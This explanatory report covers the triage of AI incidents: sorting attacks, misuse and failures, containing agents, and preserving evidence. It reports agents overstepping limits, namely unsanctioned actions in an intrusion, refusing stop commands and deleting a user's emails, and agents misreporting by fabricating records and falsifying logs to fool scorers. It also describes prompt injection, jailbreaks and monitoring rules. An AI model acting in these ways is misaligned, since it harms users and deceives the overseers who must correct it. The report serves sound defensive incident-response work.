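# Triage of AI Incidents: Deciding Early Between Attack, Misuse, Spontaneous Failure and Mixed Causes

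## What triage has to decide, and the four possible answers

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's use, failure or compromise causes harm or nearly does. Examples include a trading agent sending its owner's money to a stranger and a language model helping a criminal write malware. Triage is the early, provisional judgement of what kind of incident has happened and who should respond to it. The word comes from emergency medicine, where staff sort patients before diagnosing them. Responders to AI incidents likewise have to decide what to do with a system before they know why it went wrong. Brennen (2026) warns in *AI Incident Response Guidebook* that finding out can take weeks.

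Much of that decision depends on whether a person made the system misbehave. An intruder may come back, or may still be inside. If a customer is abusing the service, the operator (the organisation that runs the AI system and is responsible for it) can close their account. A fault in the model or its configuration will recur, whoever is using the system, until an engineer changes something. These situations can look identical for the first hours, and sometimes for much longer.

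### The work of an incident response team

Companies and public bodies had incident response teams long before they had AI systems, and guidance on AI incidents borrows heavily from the guidance for those teams. A central text in the United States is *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (SP 800-61r3; Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for technical standards. It arranges the work under six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, in which an organisation sets its policy, works out its risks and puts safeguards in place. Detect, Respond and Recover cover the response itself, in which staff find and analyse a possible compromise, act on it, and restore what it damaged. Lessons feed back into all six functions as soon as anyone learns them.

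The previous edition, from 2012, described incident response as a cycle of four phases. Nelson and colleagues say they replaced that model because recovery now often takes weeks or months. Incidents used to be rare, and a team could usually finish with one in a day or two.

Incident handlers verify that an incident has occurred, collect and analyse evidence, set priorities, limit the damage, look for root causes and restore operations. Leadership may hold the authority for drastic steps such as shutting down a critical service. Lawyers advise if there may be a prosecution or lawsuit, human resources joins if an employee may have caused the incident deliberately, and a cloud provider may be needed if it controls the machines. Whom to call depends partly on what the team thinks has happened, so triage has to come early, as the team moves from Detect to Respond.

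Nelson and colleagues separate adverse events, which have a negative consequence whatever the cause, from cybersecurity incidents. Their definition of an incident, taken from US statute, covers occurrences that jeopardise the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or systems "without lawful authority", and also violations of law, security policy or acceptable use policy. All seven of their examples involve an attacker, but AI triage first has to establish whether there was one. Presuming an attacker is tolerable with ordinary software, because if a program copies a customer database to an unknown server, somebody has usually told it to. An AI system can copy the database without anyone telling it to.

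### What the system consists of, and why the output hides the cause

For this purpose an AI system is a good deal more than its model. In NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), NIST and two US security agencies describe an agent as at least one generative model plus scaffolding, the software that equips the model with tools and lets it act. Larger systems contain several sub-agents and more software to coordinate them. (The agencies write "super intelligence" where most people would write AI because an executive order of September 2026 told federal bodies to swap the terms, as Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reported.)

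A responder needs a finer list of parts:

- The model is the trained network that turns input into output.
- The system prompt is the operator's standing text of instructions, which the model receives before anything the user types.
- The data it reads includes retrieved documents, web pages, emails and the output of other programs.
- Memory consists of notes that carry over from one session to the next.
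- Tools are the functions the model can call, such as sending a message, running code or moving money.
- Permissions are what the accounts and keys behind those tools allow.

Suppose an office assistant built from these parts emails a customer list to an outside address. Several different causes could produce the same email. The employee using the assistant may have asked it to send the list. Someone may have hidden an instruction in a web page that the assistant summarised that morning, or in a document that had been in the company's files for months. The assistant's memory may hold an outdated address. An administrator may have misconfigured the mail tool. Or the model, when asked to share the figures with the team, may have guessed wrong about who was on the team.

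Turri (2026), in *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, gives three reasons why the cause of an AI incident is hard to identify. An AI system's behaviour depends closely on its deployment, data and components. Things can go wrong at many points in its life, including during a data update, a retraining or the response to an earlier incident. Observable behaviour is also a poor guide to the cause, because researchers cannot yet fully explain what models do. Testing before release does not remove the problem. Nimura (2026), in *AI-IRS*, a presentation from Japan's AI Safety Institute, argues that real users, data and tools continue to shape the system's behaviour after deployment.

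The cause of a failure can be hard to find even in much simpler systems. Arkansas introduced an algorithm to allot hours of home care to people with disabilities, and many recipients lost hours although their health had not changed. Hoffmann (2025) recounts in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* that, despite continuing complaints, neither the agency nor the vendor found the error until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software. The software mishandled major conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and its calculations were wrong for more than 19% of the programme's beneficiaries.

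### Three questions and four answers

The possible answers depend on whether anyone intended the harm or the misbehaviour that led to it, whether that person had legitimate access to the system, and whether they targeted the AI system or used it as a tool.

An incident is a spontaneous failure if nobody intended the harm or misbehaviour, whether it came from the model, the design or the way people ran the system. It is an attack if an adversary, meaning a person or group that intends the harm or misbehaviour, makes the AI system act against its operator or users. It is misuse if someone with access deliberately uses the system to harm others. It has a mixed cause if two or more causes of different kinds were each necessary for the harm.

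| Answer | Did anyone intend it? | Legitimate access? | Target or tool? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Yes | Often not, though an insider has it | Target | Fraudulent prompts allegedly lead a trading agent to transfer 55.5 ether, a cryptocurrency, out of a wallet |
| Misuse | Yes | Normally yes | Tool | Forum users make hateful and violent recordings in celebrities' cloned voices |
| Spontaneous failure | No | Does not arise | Neither | A traffic camera misreads a pedestrian's shirt as a number plate, and an unrelated person gets the fine |
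| Mixed cause | Yes, for at least one of the causes | Varies | Varies | A planted instruction reaches an agent whose permissions are far wider than its job |

The examples of the trading agent and the camera come from *When it comes to AI incidents*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. Hoffmann describes the cloned voices, and the mixed case is invented.

The question about access is less useful for classifying an incident than the other two. An employee who corrupts the company's training data is carrying out an attack, even though they are authorized to log in. A thief who writes phishing messages through a stolen account is using the AI system as a tool, but somebody also broke in, so the responder has to trace the intrusion as well as close the account. The question mostly helps the responder decide whether to look in the operator's user and staff records or at the points where an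 outsider could have entered.

Hoffmann describes intent as a spectrum, with many incidents in the middle, where developers or deployers failed to consider the consequences or recklessly ignored harm they could easily have foreseen. For triage, carelessness counts as spontaneous failure, however blameworthy it was, because there is no adversary whose next move the responder has to anticipate, though a court may later judge it more harshly.

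"Mixed" means that the harm would not have happened without both causes, which is a stronger claim than "unsure". A responder who cannot yet tell an attack from a failure still records a provisional call, which is a working judgement of the cause with a confidence level and the facts that would change it. "Probably an attack, low confidence" is a good provisional call.

### Where jailbreaks, injections and flaws belong

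People who report an incident seldom use these four terms. They report a jailbreak, a prompt injection or an agent that "went rogue". Those are names for techniques and faults, so the responder has to work out which of the four terms applies.

A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to do what its rules forbid. The term doesn't specify whom the user meant to harm, so a jailbreak can be misuse, an attack or no incident at all. Hoffmann describes how hackers jailbreak commercial language models to get phishing emails, scam websites and malware. This is misuse, because they use the model against third parties. If a customer types similar input into a shop's support bot to make it issue refunds, the operator is the victim and the incident is an attack. If a tester does it on the operator's instructions and nothing leaks, there is no incident.

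Published schemes classify jailbreaks differently. Hoffmann puts them under attacks on AI systems, but notes that people often carry out such attacks to make misuse possible. McGregor directs the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. His *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026) counts misuse as a security incident when a hosted model serves a request it is not supposed to serve. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists jailbreaks beside data poisoning as vulnerabilities, meaning exploitable flaws that can exist before anything has happened.

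McGregor's rule is practical because an operator can quickly check whether a guardrail existed. But it makes the category depend on the operator's rules. The same request for malware would be plain misuse on a model with no restrictions and a security incident on a model with them, though the victims could not tell the difference. For triage, it is safer to record the jailbreak as a fact and decide separately whether the AI system was the target or the tool.

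Prompt injection here means instructions that someone other than the model's user or operator has hidden in material the model reads. (Hoffmann and others also use the term for text that users type in themselves.) An injection points towards attack because a third party planted it, so NIST, NSA and CISA treat an agent that obeys an adversary's injection as an instructed agent. But models sometimes mistake ordinary prose for a command, and whoever wrote "please forward this to everyone" in an email may not have meant to influence a model. If so, nobody intended the result and the incident is a spontaneous failure.

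Poisoning is the deliberate corruption of data that a model learns from or retrieves, so calling an incident poisoning classifies it as an attack. Responders should be slow to use the word, because data can also be corrupted by accident, and a model that has learned from accidentally mislabelled records may behave just as it would if an adversary had mislabelled them.

Some cases are borderline between attack and misuse under any definitions. Antisemitic groups once labelled pictures of portable ovens "Jewish baby stroller", and Google's image search ranked the pictures at the top for that phrase. Hoffmann classifies this as misuse because the groups exploited the ranking as it normally works, and no other images competed with theirs since no such product exists. *When it comes to AI incidents* lists the same event among security incidents with an attacker behind them. On the definitions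 here it is closer to an attack, because the groups used the system against the people searching with it. A responder at Google would only have needed to establish that somebody had done it on purpose.

Emergent misbehaviour is a spontaneous failure in which harmful conduct arises from training or from pursuing a task, without anyone asking for it. A standard example is reward hacking, where a model finds a way to score well without doing the task. A design flaw, such as excessive permissions, is a fault in how people built or configured the system. On its own, it also produces spontaneous failures, but it is seldom the only cause. Adversaries look for such flaws, and NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to expect that agents will frequently find and exploit them too. When the harm required both the flaw and a person who exploited it, the cause is mixed. A later section explains how to separate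 the causes.

### Whose system the question is about

Two answers can be correct for the same event. NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures its operator has imposed. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversary directed the action. In a footnote, the agencies compare this with the older idea of a cybersecurity incident. A control incident starts from an AI system, while a cybersecurity incident happens to a system or to information. An agent can cause both by breaking into another organisation's computers without direction or authorisation.

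The affected organisation then has an intruder in its network, and its staff are right to treat the event as an attack. The agent's operator finds no one in its records who gave the order, and is also right to call the event a malfunction. This report therefore covers the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in a separate section.

The same division can occur within a single product. Hoffmann gives the example of an insurance company whose customer-service chatbot runs on OpenAI's language model. OpenAI is the developer, the insurer is the deployer and the insurer's customers are the users. Suppose a customer talks the chatbot into revealing another policyholder's file. The insurer has suffered an attack, while OpenAI's staff see a user who broke the rules and a weakness in the model that may affect other clients. If the two teams don't first state whose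 system they mean, they can argue about the classification while agreeing on every fact. Naming the system in the triage decision, as in "attack on the insurer's chatbot", avoids this.

### How existing schemes divide the field

Several organisations have published categories of their own. Most use fewer than four, and what they merge affects whom a responder would call.

The simplest division is between failure and attack. In-Q-Tel (IQT), a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, and the law firm BNH.AI analyzed 169 publicly reported incidents from 1988 to 2021. Brennen reports that 95% were unintentional, meaning that no attacker was involved. She counts discrimination, user error and data drift (a gradual change in the data a model receives) as unintentional, and backdoors, data poisoning and model extraction as intentional. In checklists built on this split,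 the responder ticks "failure" or "attack" during identification, after a first look at the nature and seriousness of the event and before anyone notifies management.

Making the choice this early is sound because the team then considers an adversary while evidence of one may still exist. But two categories are too few. Every intentional item Brennen names is something an adversary does to the AI system, so misuse has no obvious place. Her definition of an incident also requires undesirable or unexpected behaviour, and a voice generator that clones a voice on request is behaving as its makers expected. A checklist can include misuse by counting deepfakes and impersonation as attacks, but responders would then look for a compromise in a system that worked normally.

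NIST divided incidents differently. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) proposed two categories for a May 2026 NIST workshop, whose invitation described AI systems as "both targets and sources of risk". "AI under attack" has the AI as object and covers adversarial compromise of its security properties, for example by prompt injection, data poisoning or model theft. "Misuse or malfunction" has the AI as subject and covers harm from its use or failure. NIST planned one workstream to update cybersecurity response practices for attacks on AI and another to write recommendations on misuse and malfunction, with particular attention to national security and public safety.

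This proposal keeps the question of whether the AI is target or tool but drops the question of intent. A state that runs offensive cyber operations through multiple accounts therefore falls in the same category as hallucinations (confident false statements) and sycophancy. The AI does the harm in both cases, but the state's operations call for closing accounts and perhaps involving the police, while sycophancy needs an engineering fix. The working definition of an attack on AI, which comes from a government playbook, is also narrower than the one in SP 800-61r3. It keeps confidentiality, integrity and availability but omits breaches of law and acceptable use policy, the clause that would most easily have let a security team claim responsibility for misuse. The line between the categories is also inconsistent. Raunak and Cihon classify model theft as an attack, but they classify distillation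 (training one model on another's outputs) as misuse when a threat actor uses it to make an uncensored version.

Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, gave the same workshop a different classification, based on whether AI is the victim or target, a deceiver, or a force-multiplier. Only the victim or target role fits the working definition. His list covers a case that the others leave out, in which the attacker uses AI and the organisation under attack runs none. Its responders face a familiar kind of cybersecurity incident, but with a faster opponent. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the workshop's report in November, still groups misuse with malfunction, separating attacks on AI systems from harms that arise from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions".

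The October category of control incidents is the newest, and it covers cases in which an agent exceeds its limits on its own, which older schemes had grouped with other malfunctions. It is awkward for triage because nobody can apply the label properly without first ruling out instructions from both the operator and an adversary, so it records the outcome of an investigation more than it helps to start one. It also leaves out failures in which no agent exceeds its limits, such as a biased risk score. NIST's catalogue of attacks, by contrast, presupposes an attacker. Its latest draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and colleagues, 2026), classifies attacks by the stage of the system's life at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

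Hoffmann's scheme, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, makes the most distinctions. She names six mechanisms of harm. Three are intentional:

- harm by design, from systems that somebody built to do harm
- misuse
- attacks on AI systems

Three are unintentional:

- AI failures
- failures of human oversight
- integration harm, where a working system does damage because it does not suit its setting

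One of her cases shows why oversight deserves its separate entry. A voice-recognition program flagged 97% of the recordings from an English test as suspicious, and human reviewers still declared more than half of those tests invalid. The British government then cancelled visas based on the results. Of the four answers here, spontaneous failure fits this case, but a responder who examined only the software would have missed the failure in human review.

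Hoffmann derived the mechanisms from more than 200 incidents in the AI Incident Database and then checked them against a random sample of 200. AI failures figured in 89 of the 200, more than any other mechanism. In another 48, she could not tell misuse from harm by design, because outsiders generally cannot see which model produced a harmful output. Her scheme lets an incident count under several mechanisms, so it comes closer than the others to allowing for mixed causes. It has no separate category for emergent misbehaviour, so an agent that evades its controls would count as an AI failure, as would a misread number plate. Harm by design matches none of the four answers. The operator of such a system wanted the harm and will not call in a response team, though the victims' investigators may well need the category.

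Judging by both sets of counts, incidents without an adversary seem to be common, but the counts are weak evidence about any particular case. The IQT figures stop in 2021, before the public had access to today's chatbots and agents. Hoffmann's database relies on journalists, who favour striking stories, and most of the attacks in it took place in experiments. In borderline cases, she assumed that harm was unintentional unless there was evidence to the contrary. That rule is fair for classifying press reports, but a responder who adopted it would be treating a lack of evidence of intent as a sign that there was none, before anyone had checked the logs.

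### Separate handling or one process

Attacks and failures may differ enough to need separate procedures from the start. *When it comes to AI incidents* argues that security incidents should be treated differently, starting from the view that security is safety with malicious actors added. For example, a facial recognition camera that systematically fails to recognise people with certain features as human harms those people. If the same camera guards a house and intruders alter their features so that it cannot detect them, the chance of a repeat depends on facts that a general incident report leaves out: how easily others could do the same, how widely the trick is known, how common the camera is, and whether other products share its components.

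Those facts also determine what the operator should publish. Keeping a weakness secret until there is a patch protects users if few people know about it, but secrecy has little use once attackers know. Accident reports don't raise this dilemma, and security professionals who demand full attack documentation for a robot injury or a human rights complaint can bury the information that matters in those cases. The article therefore proposes adding security extensions to the OECD's common framework for reporting AI incidents, or creating a parallel process. It also notes that people often cannot tell whether an incident reveals a vulnerability, and so recommends clear escalation paths from safety to security.

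Nimura argues for a single process that keeps SP 800-61r3 as the baseline and adds AI-specific capabilities. He would judge readiness by observability and controllability. Observability means that the team can monitor each component's inputs and outputs to locate the problem. Controllability means that the team can isolate and stop only the affected components while people take over their work. Neither property depends on knowing whether there is an adversary. Nimura adds that models, data and services often come from different organisations, so no single organisation can see the whole incident, which makes shared formats and procedures more valuable.

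The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different stages. The OECD.AI article is mostly about what to record and disclose, which an organisation can settle once it has some idea of the cause. Nimura is concerned with detection, containment and recovery, and detection and containment have to begin before then. If an organisation sends safety reports to one desk and security reports to another on arrival, whoever receives a report has to make the hardest judgement in the case with the least evidence. The effects of a planted instruction can look like an ordinary chatbot error, so the report could sit for days with people who have no reason to search for an intruder. A common intake avoids this by letting security specialists and the model's engineers examine the first evidence together. The handling can divide once they have made a provisional judgement about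 the cause.

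## The first hours: containing the system and keeping evidence before the cause is known

When responders do not know why an AI system is misbehaving, they first limit the harm, then preserve the evidence and record what they have done, and only then classify the incident. In practice the steps overlap. Microsoft puts containment before investigation in its guidance on AI incidents, but its investigators start work while containment is still under way. The company aims to reduce active harm within the first hour, broaden its protective measures over the next 24 hours and fix the cause later. It acts quickly because a gap in a safety filter can let through thousands of harmful outputs before a human reviewer sees the first.

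Responders secure evidence before classifying the incident because people stop looking once they have an explanation. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends securing the evidence before a preferred explanation becomes the official account. A team that decides in the first hour that the model made a mistake has little reason to save the login records that would reveal an intruder.

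The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, worked in roughly this order in July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), an automated alert showed data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. The evaluation team began reading the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project. Within an hour of the alert, staff had stopped every run and isolated the machines, and they also disabled internal access to the most capable models. Over the following hours and days, they reviewed all 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. When AISI published its account, it still could not say how far the agent had treated the exercise as fictional. Although staff responded quickly, the behaviour had begun three days before the alert.

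The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre recommends a different order, in which responders first sort a report into one or more types, such as data exposure, prompt injection or abuse of an agent's tools, then judge its severity, and then choose containment steps to match. The two approaches differ less than they seem to, because most of these types describe a visible effect. A responder can see that data is leaving the company without knowing who caused it, and can close that route immediately. Prompt injection is harder to use as a starting point, because responders must first find the planted instruction and rule out an innocent explanation.

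Someone also needs the authority to act. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) gives an example division of duties in which an engineer takes the model offline and the incident commander is accountable for the decision. An organisation that has not settled this beforehand may spend much of the first hour looking for someone who can approve the shutdown.

### Choosing a containment step

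The table shows what six common steps achieve under each of the four explanations, and what evidence they put at risk. "Pause" means freezing the running software with its memory intact rather than killing it.

| Step | If it is an attack | If it is misuse | If it is a spontaneous failure | If the cause is mixed | Evidence at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the agent | Stops the agent, but leaves the intruder's other access open | Stops this session, though the user can start another | Stops the harm until someone restarts the agent | Stops the agent's part in the harm | Little. Killing the process destroys the agent's working context |
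| Cut network access | Shuts out a remote intruder and keeps data in, but tells the intruder that someone has noticed | Protects outside victims, but may cut off every other user | Keeps errors from reaching outsiders, while local damage such as file deletion continues | Blocks outside influence and outward harm, but leaves the internal fault | Live connections, and any logs that the system sends elsewhere |
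| Revoke credentials | Disables stolen keys, though the intruder may hold others | Ends the use of a stolen or shared key, but a user with a valid account can still generate harmful text | Takes away the agent's power to act, though the fault remains | Works well if every cause relied on the same permissions | Little, if the team first copies the list of active sessions and permissions |
| Disable a tool | Closes one route, but a planted instruction may work through another | Removes the harmful capability from everyone, including honest users | May be enough if the fault lies in the tool or its settings | Breaks the chain if the harm had to pass through that tool | The tool's settings and current state |
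| Roll back the model | Helps if someone tampered with the model or its training data, but not against a planted document or stolen key | Seldom helps, and an older version may have weaker safeguards | Helps if a recent update caused the fault | Removes one cause at most | The version that misbehaved and its settings, unless the team copies them first |
| Suspend an account | Locks out an intruder who is using it, but leaves planted material in place | Stops the user directly, until they open another account | Does nothing about the fault and may shut out an innocent customer | Removes the person but leaves the weakness for the next one | Little. Deleting the account may erase its conversations |

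Revoking credentials is often the best first step when an agent is acting through outside services. AI Investigations' *First Hours* (2026), a draft playbook based on public accounts of real incidents, ranks containment steps by how much evidence they destroy and advises responders to take the least destructive one that stops the harm. The first step is to revoke the agent's keys at each service it can use. The agent can then no longer send messages, delete files or make payments, but the model keeps running, so its working context survives. The next steps are disconnecting the network, then freezing the process and, as a last resort, killing it. The playbook has no named authors, and nobody has yet tested it in a live incident, but its ranking follows from how agents store information.

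Responders should use controls that do not depend on the agent's cooperation. In one case from the playbook, an agent with access to its owner's inbox kept deleting emails despite repeated commands to stop, until the owner killed the process at the machine. Killing the process may not be enough, because an agent may have scheduled tasks, started sub-agents or opened accounts that stay active afterward. The team therefore needs to list everything the agent could reach and check each item.

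Rolling back the model and suspending an account depend much more on guessing the cause correctly. They can also mislead the team. If the harm stops after a rollback, engineers may blame the latest update when an intruder has actually paused or the fault appears in only one conversation out of fifty.

Responders can sometimes restrict a system instead of stopping it completely. Microsoft's *Incident response workflow* includes switching the agent to read-only mode, in which it can look things up but change nothing. The Isle of Man guidance also suggests requiring human approval for high-impact actions. These measures suit a service that people depend on when the harm comes from the agent's actions, but they don't prevent harm from what it writes, such as dangerous medical advice.

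### Isolating the system or deleting the problem

It is usually better to take a snapshot (a complete copy of the system's state at one moment) and isolate the original than to delete the bad memory entry, reinstall the software and restart, which a team under pressure will be tempted to do. If the service has to continue, the team can run a clean replacement beside the isolated system. A memory entry that looks like a glitch may turn out to be an intruder's instruction, and staff cannot recover it once they have deleted it. They can undo isolation if their first guess was wrong.

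Early cleanup can also fail to contain the incident. In July 2026 OpenAI took a compromised internal service offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service with the known weaknesses blocked. Within days, agents were using the rebuilt service to communicate in a new way. Restoring from backups carries a similar risk if they were made after the trouble started. In SP 800-61r3, its general guidance on incident response, NIST tells teams to check backups for signs of compromise before restoring from them.

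Withdrawing a model can hinder an investigation, even if nobody deletes the model. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model that had done most of the damage and restricted access to it. That was a reasonable way to contain a dangerous model, but it left outside investigators to work from records alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) notes that they could not question the model. A developer could keep such a model available to a few investigators on a machine with no outside connection.

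If someone is in physical danger and taking a snapshot would cause delay, the team has to cut the power instead of isolating the system first, and accept the loss of evidence. Snapshots need the same protection as the live system because they can contain working passwords and customers' personal data.

### Watching a live intruder

Responders sometimes let an attack continue so they can gather more evidence. NIST describes how organisations redirect an attacker to a sandbox, an isolated environment where staff can observe them. This delays containment, and the attacker may use the time to gain more access or compromise other systems. NIST therefore recommends that the response team discuss the plan with the legal department first.

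The case for watching is strongest when the team has good grounds for suspecting a person but does not know how many ways in that person has. If staff close the one route they have found, the intruder learns that they have noticed and can switch to another. Watching may reveal the other routes, but it is defensible only if the intruder cannot reach real data or outside victims from the sandbox and someone is ready to end the exercise at once. An intruder who uses AI agents is harder to watch safely, because the agents can try many things while a person reads one log entry.

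Watching a spontaneous failure is much less useful, because engineers can often reproduce it later through replay, which means running the system again on its recorded inputs, without exposing anyone to further harm. Watching misuse usually means letting a customer continue to hurt other people. While the cause is unknown, a team can justify little more than a very short observation. AI Investigations suggests 60 seconds, if it is safe, because the agent's current actions are evidence.

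### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

Responders also need to know how long they can investigate before they must stop the system. OpenAI set a limit in August 2026, after the July intrusion at Hugging Face. Before the intrusion, on-call staff had investigated an alert without stopping the run. The limit is part of an expanded programme in which automated monitors read the models' written reasoning and actions during training and testing. The most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

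The rule reverses the usual burden of proof. A responder who is unsure whether the alert is real must pause the activity, even without knowing whether an intruder, an employee or the model is responsible. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting the activity, so the activity could still continue for about an hour in total. The company is also developing software that would terminate an evaluation if nobody answers the page. Termination can destroy an agent's working context, so the software should save a snapshot first.

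The obvious cost is needless stoppages. Let *p* be the probability that an alert is real, *C* the cost of a needless pause, and *L* the extra loss from letting a real incident continue. Pausing is cheaper on average when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which is the same as

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

Suppose, for illustration, that a needless pause wastes $20,000 in idle computers and lost time, while an unchecked incident would cost $1 million. Pausing is then worthwhile whenever the chance that the alert is real exceeds about 2%. A strict rule therefore makes sense for research runs, which staff can usually resume later. If a needless pause would cost $500,000, because the system routes ambulances or clears payments, the threshold rises to about 33%. An operator in that position would do better to disable one tool or hand the work over to people than to copy OpenAI's rule.

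Frequent false alarms also do harm that the formula leaves out. People who are paged every night learn to dismiss alerts quickly, and they begin to accept "probably" where the rule requires "conclusively". An adversary who knew about the rule could also set off alerts deliberately to shut a service down. Both problems are reasons to reserve the deadline for a small class of severe alerts, as OpenAI does. Microsoft similarly considers an unnecessary escalation a minor problem and a delayed one potentially severe.

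OpenAI reports that its present monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This is the company's own judgement in hindsight, and it concerns detection. Only experience can show whether tired staff will pause an expensive run on an ambiguous alert.

### What to save, and how long it lasts

Some evidence disappears the moment a process ends, and some lasts for months. Responders should collect the most fragile items first.

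| What to save | What it can help to establish | How it disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Full context: the system prompt, the user's messages and everything else the model had in front of it | Whether anyone gave an instruction, and where it came from | Immediately, if someone kills the process before saving it. Long-running agents may also condense their own context and drop the details |
| Retrieved documents, emails and web pages | Whether the material contained a planted instruction | Whenever the owner edits or removes it, so the team needs a copy as well as a link |
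| Tool calls, their results, and the state of each tool before and after | What the system actually did | At different rates for each service. Deleted email often stays recoverable for about 30 days |
| Reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working towards an answer | Which goal or misreading preceded the action | With the developer's logs, which the operator may not be able to see |
| Versions of the model, system prompt and surrounding software, with their change logs | Whether a recent change introduced the fault | Within weeks, as providers update models without notice |
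| Sampling settings, such as the temperature (how much chance enters the output) and the random seed | Whether a replay is a fair repeat of the original run | Immediately, unless the software logs them with each call |
| The agent's memory and stored notes | Whether an earlier session shaped this one | As the agent overwrites them, or when someone tidies up |
| Access logs: accounts, keys, addresses and login times | Whether an outsider or an unexpected user had access | On the provider's schedule, sometimes within 30 days |
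| Written accounts from the people involved | What they asked for, saw and changed | Over a few days, as memories fade and people compare stories |

Contracts and privacy settings greatly affect how long records are kept. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reported that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a violation of its usage policies. This biases late investigations toward misuse, because records of detected misuse may survive for two years, while records of an ordinary malfunction, which breaks no policy, are deleted after a month. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default, so an operator with such an agreement has records only if it keeps its own logs.

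Microsoft recognises the same conflict. Minimal logging and anonymised inputs protect users but leave investigators with less evidence of what an attacker did. It advises organisations to decide how to balance the two before an incident. For sensitive prompts, the Isle of Man guidance suggests storing a redacted version as a compromise, or a hash with the time, user and model. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a text. It can confirm that a copy from somewhere else is genuine, but if nobody kept a copy, investigators cannot recover the text from it. Redaction can also remove the sentence that caused the problem. Encrypting the full text and restricting who can open it would serve an investigation better.

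Once the fragile items are safe, the team should ask every outside provider that same day to extend its retention period. The team should also hash each file it copies and work only on the copies, so it can later show that nobody has altered the originals.

### What causal analysis needs

The list has to be long because, as Ezell and colleagues explain, agent incidents can have several kinds of causes, which require different evidence. Like investigators in aviation and other safety-critical fields, they treat an incident as the end of a chain of causes, which they sort into three groups. System factors are built into the agent, such as its training data or system prompt. Contextual factors arise from the particular situation, such as an unclear request, a broken tool or a web page with hidden instructions. Cognitive errors are visible failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly,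 though the term does not imply that agents think as people do. Reasoning traces, actions and timestamps help identify all three. User prompts and retrieved pages mainly reveal contextual factors, and change logs mainly reveal system factors.

A missing record can lead a team to suspect the wrong cause. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, brought up alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. A responder who had only the conversations might have suspected the model's training. The cause was a change to the system prompt that told the chatbot to give a specific response on a political topic, so the useful record was the prompt's change history, which can help identify who edited it.

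Public incident databases cannot fill such gaps because they depend on news reports and voluntary submissions, and companies have little incentive to volunteer users' prompts or details of their software. Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a malicious email with hidden instructions extract confidential data. Public information showed that an attacker could plant the instructions and that the software failed to filter them. It did not show whether the model had failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from the user's request, or had distinguished them and complied anyway. Finding out would require the intermediate prompts and reasoning traces, which Microsoft had not published.

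Developers have this kind of information about their own systems but rarely share their analyses. A responder who searches a public database for a similar case will therefore usually find what happened and who was harmed, but at best a broad technical label for the cause.

The framework has limits as a guide to triage. It does not sort causes by intent, so a prompt injection appears among the contextual factors alongside a web page behind a paywall. Its recommended logs use anonymised user identifiers, which an operator must have a lawful way to link to accounts when investigating misuse. Ezell and colleagues did not have the full set of records for EchoLeak, so the paper does not show that their list would have settled a real case.

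### Recording the response

The responders' own actions become part of the evidence. If someone disables the mail tool at 14:05, the agent may produce a burst of errors and try unusual workarounds at 14:06, and a colleague who reads the log a week later could mistake this behavior for the original fault. AI Investigations recommends keeping a plain text file that lists every action with the time, the person and the reason, and a separate list of what the team does not yet know. NIST also advises teams to protect these records from alteration and restrict who can read them, partly because they may name employees under suspicion.

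Operators and witnesses should each write down what they remember before they discuss it, and preferably before they read the agent's output. Responders should wait before asking the agent to explain itself, because its explanation may be fluent but false, and asking adds text to the context the team is trying to preserve. In a 2025 incident, an agent from the software company Replit falsely said that a rollback was impossible and fabricated records. An agent's explanation is worth keeping as an example of its output, but the team should not rely on it as an account of events.

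### When the records themselves are wrong

Teams cannot assume that the logs are accurate, whatever cause they suspect. An intruder may delete entries to hide a break-in. A customer may misuse a service through someone else's account, so that the activity is logged under the wrong person's name. The agent may produce false records, as the Hugging Face investigation showed.

Two staff members of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety research group Redwood Research studied about 1,300 transcripts from that incident. They found clear evidence of deliberate falsification in at least 96 of them, or about 7%. All the examples were small-scale tests and easy to recognise. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because their automated search missed some cases that they found by other means, and they could not rule out subtler falsification. Judging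 by their written reasoning, the agents seem to have been trying to fool an automated scorer rather than human investigators, but false entries can mislead investigators too.

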